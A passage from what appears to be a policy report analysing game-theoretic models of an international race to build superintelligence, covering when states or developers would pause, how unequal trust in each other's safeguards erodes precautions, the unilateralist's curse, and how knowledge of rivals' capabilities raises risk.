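This formula, which is also this report's own, applies when q is below v. With v = 0.5 and e = 0.8, a player with q = 0.4 should hold if it is more than 62 per cent sure that its rival will hold too. At q = 0.2, the threshold falls to 21 per cent. A government that is more afraid of losing control therefore needs less evidence of its rival's restraint to justify holding.

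Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that inspections need not be perfect. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because transparency conflicts with security. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. AI in general is a poor candidate for a treaty because its military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. A project to build ASI would be easier to pick out, since it would need the largest data centres and no part of the economy would yet depend on its product. Katzke and Futerman concede that this could change if developers learned to train ASI across scattered sites or with far less computing power.

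### How well the steps hold up

This argument depends more on the assumption that states care only about survival than on the three dangers. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing from a safe win that it doesn't already have when nobody builds. That makes v equal to 1 in the build-or-hold game, and mutual restraint can then last at any q below 1, so Katzke and Futerman need only a "non-negligible" probability of disaster. But at least one advocate they quote, Amodei, wants more than survival. He has written of using AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A government that wants dominance, or new medicines and faster growth, has a lower v, so whether restraint can last depends on the size of the danger.

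Even a state that wants only to survive may build an ASI, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose the US is 90 per cent confident that it can control an ASI, and thinks China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the US does not. If the US considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, building carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 per cent chance, so it builds. An inspection regime that lowered its estimate of China's chance of building to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. The US would also hold back if it were only 70 per cent confident of control, unless it thought China was more than 30 per cent likely to build.

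The danger of war could restrain even governments that are confident of control. Suppose a lone builder provokes a war with probability *w*, and war is as bad as disaster. Building alone is then worth q(1 − w). By this report's calculation, if q = 0.9 and v = 0.5, mutual restraint can last only if w is above 44 per cent, which is a very high risk of war. For a government that regards disaster as much worse, with v = 0.8, the threshold falls to 11 per cent.

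Root finds that military danger pushes states towards competition instead. In his simplest model, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding destabilising "wonder weapons" or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes competition worse. So does repeated play, although repetition often helps players cooperate, as it can in the model of Abraham and colleagues. Only cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment push his players towards cooperation. His result seems to differ from Katzke and Futerman's because of whether restraint keeps a state out of the fighting. A state can protect itself by not having an ASI project if attackers strike only at such projects, but not if each side gains by striking first regardless.

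In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could gain an advantage decisive enough to dominate the losers completely, and they expect cooperation to deliver most of the benefits that racing promises. If winning brings less, the case for racing is weaker, but so are two of the dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*. Rivals would have less reason to bomb a project that could not dominate them, and the assumptions would no longer imply the rapid progress that makes control so hard. The two papers reach similar conclusions from premises that partly conflict, so their arguments can't simply be combined.

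Governments may also act on a false belief about domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against ASI. But a state that wrongly fears a disarming first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

### Leaders may rank the outcomes differently

Katzke and Futerman treat each state as one player with one interest in survival. In practice leaders choose, and they may not rank the outcomes as citizens would. The danger of concentrated power is the clearest case, because citizens would lose power to the people who command the system. An ambitious leader could start a race to gain that power, even though voters have reason to oppose it.

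A leader and the public can disagree about racing even if they agree about the danger. Suppose both put q at 0.7, but citizens regard disaster as far worse than the status quo, with v = 0.9, while their leader has v = 0.5. By this report's calculations, the race is an assurance game under the citizens' payoffs and a prisoner's dilemma under the leader's. A leader could have a lower v for political or personal reasons. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party is also trying to win the next election, and its short-term choices may conflict with the country's long-term interest. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that building ASI quickly could be the difference, for an individual, between dying of old age and living almost forever. The post's author replied that this probably doesn't influence governments, but might well influence the heads of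 laboratories.

Some evidence suggests a gap between leaders and the public. Roussel and colleagues report a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as declaring in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is weak evidence of what he would choose under a treaty he trusted, but it suggests that the prize matters more to him than the danger.

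The post is more hopeful about the companies. Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more, and the heads of most leading Western laboratories signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The post infers that, given these views, cooperation with China should be possible. But that also depends on how bad they think disaster would be. A 10 per cent risk is enough to justify cooperating only for someone who dreads disaster at least nine times as much as they value winning, and the public statements don't show whether a given executive does.

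### When a state would pause

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state would rather pause than race. Their two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, choose their policies once and at the same time. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The *capability gap* Δ is the frontrunner's lead, starting from 0 at parity.
- The *winner's advantage* *W* plays the part of enmity, so a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
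- The cost of lost control *C* sets the value of a catastrophe at −C for both states. C can exceed 1, so a state may fear catastrophe more than it wants to win.
- The uncertainty σ determines how far luck decides the winner.

A state that races gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability but runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins always keeps control. When both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is one half if the two are equally capable.

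The formula in Roussel and colleagues' model always produces a winner, even when both states pause. Pausing therefore in effect means building with every precaution, although they present the model as one of a moratorium. For the same reason, σ measures how little a lead or a shortcut helps, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all.

Write *R* for the rival's chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, and *B* for (1 − s)/σ, where s is the safety level of a racing state. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

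C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × R − 1.

It prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × R − 1.

The frontrunner and the laggard have different values of R, so the two conditions produce four thresholds. Depending on where C lies, the states are in one of four "worlds":

- In *Preemption*, the only equilibrium is that both race.
- In *Trust*, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game.
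- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- In *Safe Harmony*, the only equilibrium is that both pause.

When two equally capable states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If C is below about 1.6, this gain outweighs the added danger and the states are in Preemption. Above that level, mutual pausing is stable. Pausing while the other state races is worthwhile only if C is at least about 8.9. This threshold is much higher because a racing rival will probably win anyway. A state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning but lowers the total risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent.

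When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in Trust, and the confidence they need in each other to pause falls quickly as C rises. By this report's calculation, a state should pause at C = 2 only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause, while at C = 5 it needs to be only 20 per cent sure.

When one state has a clear lead (Δ = 0.2), it wins 88 per cent of the time if both choose the same policy. This frontrunner will pause at any C if the laggard pauses, and above a C of about 1.4 it will pause even if the laggard races. The laggard needs a C of about 3.6 before it will pause when the frontrunner does. At C = 2 the states are therefore in Subversion. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, and the frontrunner pauses anyway because it is still the favourite. The total risk of catastrophe is then nearly 6 per cent, compared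 with 15 per cent if both raced. Above a C of 3.6 both states pause, and neither has to trust the other to do so, because the laggard knows that the frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard does. A treaty between unequal states therefore depends mainly on persuading the laggard that a catastrophe would be terrible.

More uncertainty also favours restraint. With σ = 0.2, racing alone against an equal rival raises the chance of winning to only 68 per cent, and the two thresholds at parity fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

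In the opposite case, as σ approaches zero, a racing state is sure to beat an equal that pauses. The paused state then has no influence on the risk, and the threshold for pausing alone rises without limit. Tan describes the same situation and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff. There, a player that waits expects to survive because retaliation deters the enemy, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Nobody could retaliate in this way against a state that already controlled ASI.

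### When danger and speed rise together

The model uses one number, 1 − s, for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings, so a government that comes to think racing more dangerous must also think it faster. If the risk from racing doubles to 30 per cent, the threshold for mutual pausing falls, but the threshold for pausing alone more than doubles. Pausing alone then achieves almost nothing, because a racing state has a 95 per cent chance of beating an equally matched rival that pauses.

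The table gives the thresholds for two equally capable states, calculated for this report from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues. In the last row, the risk doubles but the speed gained by racing stays the same. This departs from their model, which links the two.

| Assumptions at parity | Mutual pausing is stable from | Pausing alone pays from |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 15% | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
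| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1, risk 15% | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, risk 15% | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 30%, more speed | C = 0.6 | C = 21 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 30%, same speed | C = 0.3 | C = 3.1 |

When speed stays the same, greater danger makes both kinds of restraint easier. Warning governments that haste is dangerous should therefore slow a race, unless the warning also convinces them that they must hurry to win.

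A warning that even careful builders may fail has no such effect in this model. Suppose that a winner keeps control with probability qs, so that even a paused state may lose control. By this report's own calculation, q then divides out of the comparison between pausing and racing, as it did in the extended model of Armstrong and colleagues, and none of the thresholds change. Fear of losing control encourages restraint here only if states think that catastrophe would be very bad or that haste makes it more likely.

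The 15 per cent figure may also be too high. In one of the surveys behind it, between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. But these surveys concern the overall risk from advanced AI, whereas the model uses the *additional* risk from racing instead of pausing. If much of the danger would remain even with every precaution, the additional risk could be well below 15 per cent.

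Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would bring a pause closer. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures; polls showing public concern; and the safety institutes that governments founded from late 2023. This evidence shows that many people take the danger seriously, but it does not measure C, which is how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be compared with how good victory would be. For example, a government can found a safety institute and still value victory enough to race.

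### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

The disagreement about which game describes the race is partly about parameter values. The model in RAND's prisoner's dilemma report becomes an assurance game if haste is harmful enough, and the model of Roussel and colleagues becomes a prisoner's dilemma if C is low enough. Fudenberg and Koh also find both cases in their richer model. Players can expect a bad outcome and still face the dilemma, since the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe may race even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

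Much of the popular argument draws on a comparison with nuclear weapons. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* responds to Hunter Ash, who says that states can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas people who fear AGI think that building it and "firing" it are the same act. A state that held back would have nothing to fire in return. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

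The post replies that nuclear weapons involve two different games. In the first, states decide whether to build them. Suppose building costs 1 and lets a state take 2 from an unarmed rival. Each state then does better by building, whatever the other does, but if both build, each ends up at −1 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second game, armed states decide whether to fire. If a state expects its rival to hold fire, it prefers to do the same, because it gets 0 if neither fires and −2 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation. If it expects an attack, it prefers to strike too, because it gets −4 by striking and −5 by waiting. This is an assurance game, and the post argues that building ASI resembles it, because the builder may destroy itself. Ash's 50 per cent is then correct only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as victory is good.

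The post and Roussel and colleagues nevertheless disagree about what holds an agreement together. In the post, the chance of control is crucial to whether mutual restraint is stable, but the dread of losing to a rival has no effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller winner's advantage makes mutual pausing easier to sustain, and a shared q has no effect. The results differ because the models define a pause differently. In the post, a rival that pauses stops building and cannot win, so each side need only consider whether building alone is worth the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a rival that pauses keeps building carefully and can still win, so the temptation to overtake it remains. Two governments that fear each other greatly and doubt that anyone can control ASI would therefore find it easier to keep an agreement not to build than an agreement to build slowly.

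Roussel and colleagues credit Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025), together with *The Manhattan Trap*, with moving the discussion from prisoner's dilemmas to trust. States in a prisoner's dilemma could also try to escape it by changing the payoffs. For example, rivals might pool their model weights (the numbers that encode a trained AI system) and cut off any member that broke agreed limits. In the build-or-hold game at q = 0.7, building alone is worth 0.70 and mutual restraint 0.50, so losing access to the pool would have to lower a cheat's payoff by more than 0.20 to make cheating unprofitable. The threat of exclusion would not deter a laboratory that could train a small system below the limit of detection and then scale it up before the others reacted.

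Threats can also change the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* discusses mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, covertly or by cyberattack if possible and by physical attack as a last resort. Such a threat could restrain even a government that felt certain of controlling its system, and it would operate before superintelligence existed, when retaliation was still possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count MAIM as racing, because it slows both sides. But they warn that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

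Most of these models also assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one too, some players should hold back even when their rivals do not. A comment by the author of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* mentions this possibility, and Roussel and colleagues list continued development by the loser among the complications they leave out. In the build-or-hold game, suppose that when both players build, both systems must stay under control, each with an independent chance of q. By this report's own working, building alongside a rival is then worth q²(1 − e/2), while holding is still worth (1 − e)q. Holding is better when

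q < (1 − e)/(1 − e/2),

which is one third at e = 0.8. In the original game a shared q could not persuade anyone to stand aside. Here it can, because a second uncontrollable system adds to the danger instead of merely replacing the first.

These calculations give the two sides the same view of the danger, except where leaders and citizens differ. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective quantity and leave modeling each state's own belief about it to later work. They expect that differences between the two states' beliefs would matter, as would how much each state knew about the other's belief.

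## When each team trusts its own control more than its rivals'

Several AI developers say that advanced AI is dangerous and that this is why they, rather than someone else, should build it. Such a developer can be pessimistic about anyone's ability to control advanced AI and still race, as long as it is more pessimistic about its rivals' ability than its own.

### The argument in developers' words

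Anthropic is the clearest case. In *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, its founders explain that they started the company because AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution did, and they were not confident that it would go well. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach reconstructs their reasoning that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded laboratories reach the frontier, so those laboratories need to be there. Anthropic has called this a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a Hacker News commenter.

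In February 2026, Anthropic used the same argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. It wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

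Tan finds similar reasoning at other companies and calls it "benevolent preemption". Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a correction to the misaligned systems he expected from OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a democratic, American-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Tan treats both as beliefs in superior safety, but this fits Musk better than Altman. Someone who worries about an authoritarian AGI may well expect its builders to control it, in which case the worry is ordinary enmity rather than doubt about their safety.

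Strategists mostly talk about enmity too. Aschenbrenner titled a chapter "The free world must prevail", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records. Neither statement is about who can control the system. The difference matters because proof that a rival has excellent safeguards would reassure someone who fears an accident but alarm someone who fears domination.

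The strongest safety argument for racing doesn't depend on hostility between teams. Suppose someone is certain to build advanced AI, and a careful team would keep control of it 70 per cent of the time, while its careless rival would do so only 35 per cent of the time. If the careful team withdraws, everyone's chance of a safe outcome halves. The team may therefore be right to compete even if it thinks 70 per cent is terribly low.

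Joseph Rotblat's history shows how trusting one's own side more than a rival can go wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that Rotblat, a physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

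### Unequal trust works like enmity

This report extends the no-information race of Armstrong and colleagues to show how such beliefs affect precautions. Suppose each team puts its own controllability at *a* and its rivals' at *b*. It then expects to keep control with probability *a* × *s* if it wins, and expects a rival that wins to keep control with probability *b* × *s*.

1. The team's own win is worth as to it, and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)bs.
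2. Winning in place of a rival is therefore worth s[a − (1 − e)b].
3. As before, a cut of ε in safety raises the chance of winning by ε/μ. It costs aε/n, because the team might have won anyway.
4. Setting the gain equal to the loss and dividing by a gives

s = μ/(e′n), where e′ = 1 − (1 − e)b/a,

again with a ceiling of 1. The original formula survives, with the *effective enmity* e′ in place of e. When a and b are equal, e′ is simply e. Otherwise only their ratio counts, so a team that rates itself at 0.8 and its rival at 0.4 behaves just like one that rates itself at 0.2 and its rival at 0.1.

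The table shows two teams with mild enmity (e = 0.2) and μ = 0.8.

| Rival's controllability as a share of one's own (b/a) | Effective enmity (e′) | Safety level (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Teams with mild enmity don't cut precautions if they distrust each other's control only a little. But if each team thinks the other is only half as able as itself to keep control, both drop a third of their precautions. Even two teams with no enmity would then drop a fifth of theirs, because e′ would be 0.5.

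Both teams can hold this belief, but they can't both be right. Suppose each rates its own control at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.45. If both are actually at 0.9, the race lowers the winner's chance of keeping control from 90 per cent, with full precautions, to 60 per cent. If both are at 0.45, the chance falls from 45 to 30 per cent. If one team is right about both itself and its rival, it falls from 67.5 to 45 per cent. The race lowers the chance of control by a third in every case, even when the better team's low opinion of its rival is accurate.

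Most of the damage comes from the distrust being mutual. If only one of the two teams thinks its rival is half as capable, and the other trusts both equally, the distrustful team lowers its safety level to about 0.92 and the other keeps every precaution. When both are distrustful, each time one team cuts its precautions, the other sees a victory by that team as more dangerous and cuts its own in response. In the one-sided case, the distrustful team also wins about 59 per cent of the time, so the race favours the team that thinks more highly of itself.

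Fear of disaster helps less than it did under equal trust. If disaster is worth −C, the effective enmity becomes

e′ = 1 − (1 − e/(1 + C))b/a.

As C grows, the effect of ordinary enmity on e′ shrinks toward zero but the effect of distrust remains, so e′ never falls below 1 − b/a. In the example where b/a is one half, safety cannot rise above 0.8, however large C is. If teams trust their rivals' control as much as their own, they always return to full precautions once C is large enough.

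### The saviour premium

Tan reaches a more alarming result with a similar belief. In that model, the player who deploys AGI first pays a cost I and gets a prize V if the system is safe, the other player gets nothing, and both lose D if it is not. Let π_self be a player's estimate of the chance that its own system is safe, and π_rival its estimate for the rival's. Deploying first is better than following by

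π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is the *saviour premium*, the value a player puts on keeping a less careful rival from going first. It is zero when the two estimates are equal, so the size of the catastrophe drops out of Tan's basic model. When a player trusts itself more than its rival, a larger catastrophe makes that player more eager to deploy.

Even a small gap in trust can have a strong effect. Suppose I = 10, π_self = 0.6 and π_rival = 0.5, a gap of ten percentage points (these numbers are illustrative, not Tan's). Without the premium, a player would deploy first once the prize exceeded 16.7. With D = 50, that threshold falls to 8.3, and with D = 100 the player would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. Tan concludes that the people most worried about catastrophe, if they also think poorly of their rivals' safeguards, have the strongest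 reason to hurry.

In the extended race above, teams can make their own win safer, so dread still raises safety, but only up to a limit. That race better describes a developer that could still improve its safeguards, while Tan's better describes one with a finished system and a rival about to launch.

Very little other formal work addresses this. Armstrong and colleagues listed unequal enmity and uncertainty about safety as possible refinements in 2013, but recent modellers have mostly not pursued them. Fudenberg and Koh make the hazard a known function of the firms' technology levels, so their firms cannot disagree about it. Those firms can be too optimistic, but only about the profits from scaling up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger is the same whichever firm leads. Roussel and colleagues give the two states different thresholds for pausing, but only because one state is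 ahead. Of the models from 2025 and 2026 covered in this report, only Tan's gives a player different beliefs about its own safety and its rival's, and Tan describes those beliefs as ad hoc, since nothing in the model explains where they come from.

### Whether someone will build anyway

The saviour premium compares building advanced AI first with building it second. Both the premium and the best case for racing set out earlier leave out the possibility that nobody builds it.

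Suppose a team could win for certain by building now, rates its own control at a = 0.7, has mild enmity (e = 0.2) and fears disaster enough to value the status quo at 0.9. If it trusts its rival's control equally, the rival's win is worth 0.56 to it, and by this report's calculation it should build only if it thinks the rival is more than 59 per cent likely to build otherwise. If it rates the rival's control at 0.35, the rival's win is worth only 0.28, and the threshold drops to 32 per cent. Distrust makes building easier to justify, but a team that thinks its rival is likely enough to hold back should still hold back too, however little it trusts the rival's control.

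So the argument needs evidence about what rivals intend as well as how careful they are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a team that builds advanced AI because it believes someone else would anyway may be helping to make that belief true.

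### Why the builder tends to be an optimist

Even when teams are honest, unselfish and right on average, the one that builds is likely to have made a mistake in its own favour. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on a private estimate of whether the step is worthwhile. The outcome then depends on the most optimistic estimate, even if the average estimate is accurate. Auctions have a similar *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

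Suppose the true q is 0.4, and five teams estimate it with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each team builds if its estimate is above 0.5, the status-quo value in the earlier example. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly building. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one team builds is about 58 per cent. With ten teams it would be 82 per cent. A team that builds believes, on average, that it has a 55 per cent chance of keeping control.

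The saviour premium is a separate problem from this curse, although Tan presents it as a version of the curse. The curse can arise without distrust, and Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it. It can also arise without bias. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), treats a general tendency towards optimism as a further problem, which could lead even a single agent to go ahead wrongly.

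The figure of 58 per cent depends heavily on the teams' errors being independent. AI developers read the same papers, hire from one another and test similar systems, so their errors are probably correlated. By this report's own calculations, the chance that at least one team builds falls to about 41 per cent if the correlation between any two teams' errors is 0.5, and to 16 per cent, the same as for one team, if the errors are identical. But identical errors would also lead all five teams to build together when they do go wrong, with no team left to object.

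Pooling estimates also helps less when teams' errors are correlated. Five teams that acted on the average of their estimates would build wrongly about 1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but about 10 per cent of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a LessWrong discussion, similarly argues that agreement among forecasters is stronger evidence when they don't usually agree. Shared evidence is most useful when it makes everyone's estimate more accurate. If it halved the standard deviation of each team's error to 0.05 and left the remaining errors independent, the chance that somebody builds would fall from 58 to 11 per cent.

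A clever enough team could also correct for the curse by itself. Another LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that a decision to go ahead matters only if nobody else would have done so. In that case, everybody else must have judged it a bad idea, which is a reason to doubt one's own judgement. In the post's example, 15 agents each have a private impression that is right 75 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, an agent with a favourable impression acts on it only about 15 per cent of the time. By this report's calculation from the post's formulas, that lowers the chance of a harmful project going ahead from 99 to 43 per cent, but leaves an 18 per cent chance that nobody takes up a good one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

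This correction is hard to apply to a race that has already begun, because it relies on other people's inaction, and here the rivals are building. A team also cannot safely conclude from this that its rivals think the system is controllable, because they may be building only because they distrust that team.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a problem with voting. The people able to take the step may be those who thought well enough of it to acquire the ability, while the doubters have already dropped out. A vote among leading AI developers would exclude everyone who decided against founding an AI company because it seemed too dangerous. Still, scientists have collectively held back before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar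 conference the following February.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions usually keep the curse under control. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little damage, because later trials are meant to catch the mistake. He expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thinks future AI fits all three descriptions. Rare dangers also leave little data, so opinions about them vary more widely. In the five-team example, if the standard deviation of the errors doubled to 0.2, the chance that at least one team builds would rise to 84 per cent.

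### When one team really is more careful

A developer could object that the curse doesn't address its claim that the outcome does depend on who builds the AI. Developers may differ in how careful they are. Tan expects that if players could choose how much to invest in safety research, they would end up with different chances of success. A player could then be right to rate itself above its rivals.

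Real differences in controllability between teams weaken the curse but don't remove it. Suppose the teams' true controllability varies around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each team estimates its own with an error of the same size. By this report's calculation, the most confident of five teams will on average estimate its controllability at 0.56, when the true figure is 0.48. That team does have more control than its rivals, who average 0.38, but less than it thinks. If the status quo is worth 0.5, it would build when it should have held back. Whether its confidence does harm again depends on whether one of the others would have built.

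The other reply is that a careful team that is ahead can use its lead to take more precautions. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this when teams know each other's capabilities. A leader ahead by Δ can then set its safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the usual maximum of 1, before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake.

With unequal trust, however, the second team's opinion limits how safe the leader can be. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to s − Δ. It values winning that way at a(s − Δ), where a is now its rating of itself, and values letting the leader win at (1 − e)bs, where b is its rating of the leader. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than Δ/e′ (again, this report's own working). With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.2, a leader whose rival trusts it can take every precaution. If the rival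 thinks the leader is only half as able as itself to keep control, the leader has to drop half of its precautions to stay ahead, however careful it really is.

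## What knowing a rival's capability does to risk

A careful leader can use its lead to take precautions only if its rival knows how far behind the leader it is. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that nobody knows the size of this gap. Armstrong and colleagues also solved their model for teams that know their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). Both kinds of knowledge make disaster more likely, although any single team would be glad to have them.

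### Good for the team that knows, bad for everyone

If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2 and neither knows any capability, both take every precaution and each expects a payoff of 0.5. Suppose one team then secretly learns both capabilities while its rival still takes every precaution. If the informed team is ahead, it keeps all its precautions and wins. If it is behind by less than 1, it drops just enough precautions to get in front. By this report's calculation, its expected payoff rises to 0.71, its rival's falls to 0.125, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 17 per cent.

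Secretly knowing a rival's capability can't hurt a team, because the team could always ignore the information. The knowledge can hurt once the rival has it too, because the rival then also changes its behaviour. If both teams know both capabilities, and each is aware that the other knows, each team's expected payoff is only 0.29. So each team has a reason to spy, even though both would be better off if neither could.

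Teams that start with equal prospects can't gain on average from anything that lowers safety. Bova and colleagues write a team's average payoff as the winner's average safety multiplied by a number that depends only on enmity (e) and the number of teams. For two teams, that number is 1 − e/2. Armstrong and colleagues call knowledge of a rival's capability an *information hazard*, Nick Bostrom's term for true information that can cause harm when it spreads.

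### When each team knows only its own capability

With private information, a team can set its safety level according to its capability, x. Considering the same small cut in safety as before gives the equilibrium for two teams.

1. A stronger team ends up with a higher score, so a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ, the chance that its rival is weaker.
2. Let safety rise with capability at a rate r. Each extra unit of capability then adds only 1 − r to a team's score, because the team spends the rest on precautions.
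3. A cut of ε in safety therefore overtakes any rival whose capability is higher by less than ε/(1 − r). The chance of such a rival is ε/(μ(1 − r)).
4. Winning in place of that rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/(μ(1 − r)). The cost is εx/μ, because the team might have won anyway.
5. Setting the two equal gives se = x(1 − r). A straight line through zero satisfies this, with s = x/(1 + e).

With n teams the same argument gives

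s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), with a ceiling of 1.

At e = 1 and μ = 2, a team in the middle of the capability range takes half the possible precautions, and only a team at the top takes all of them. A weak team knows it will probably lose, so its precautions would seldom protect anyone and it gives up little by dropping them. Dropping them makes it faster, so stronger teams drop some of their own precautions to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know whether it is weak or strong stays careful because it might win.

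The winner has the higher of two randomly drawn capabilities, which averages two thirds of μ. If μ is at most 1 + e, the risk of disaster is therefore 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)).

### When everyone knows everyone's capability

With public information, a leader ahead by Δ can take a safety level of up to Δ/e before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake by cutting its own safety. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1.

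With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes 40 per cent of the precautions. The runner-up would have to drop to 20 per cent to overtake. Winning at that level is worth 0.2 to the runner-up, the same as letting the leader win. If the leader took 50 per cent, the runner-up could win at 30 per cent, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it gets from losing, so it would overtake. The runner-up also has to stay close behind for this to be an equilibrium. If it took more precautions, the leader could take more too without being overtaken.

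Two equally capable teams take no precautions, however mild the enmity between them, because either could win by being slightly less careful. The average gap between two randomly drawn capabilities is μ/3, so when μ is no more than e, the risk is 1 − μ/(3e). For larger μ, Armstrong and colleagues' two-team formula simplifies to e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
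|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Most of the increase in risk comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning the rival's as well makes a smaller difference, and in the last two rows it reduces the risk. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless summarise the finding as a danger of knowing too much about a rival's progress.

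### Why private and public information change places

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the change to the different conditions that produce a dangerous winner. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. With public information, the winner is dangerous when the top two teams are close in capability, which can happen even if both are strong. As capability matters more (larger μ), the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ, but the chance of a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Private information is therefore safer when capability matters a great deal.

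The effect of enmity also depends on whether capabilities are public, as the two middle rows of the table show. When they are public, nearly all the danger disappears if enmity is mild, since even a small lead discourages the runner-up. When they are private, keeping enmity mild hardly reduces the danger. The weakest team has almost no chance of winning, so even the slightest enmity makes it drop its precautions. Weaker teams cut precautions more, which bunches scores together, so a team can overtake many possible rivals with a small cut. At μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.01, this report's calculation gives a risk of 2 per cent with public information and 67 per cent with private.

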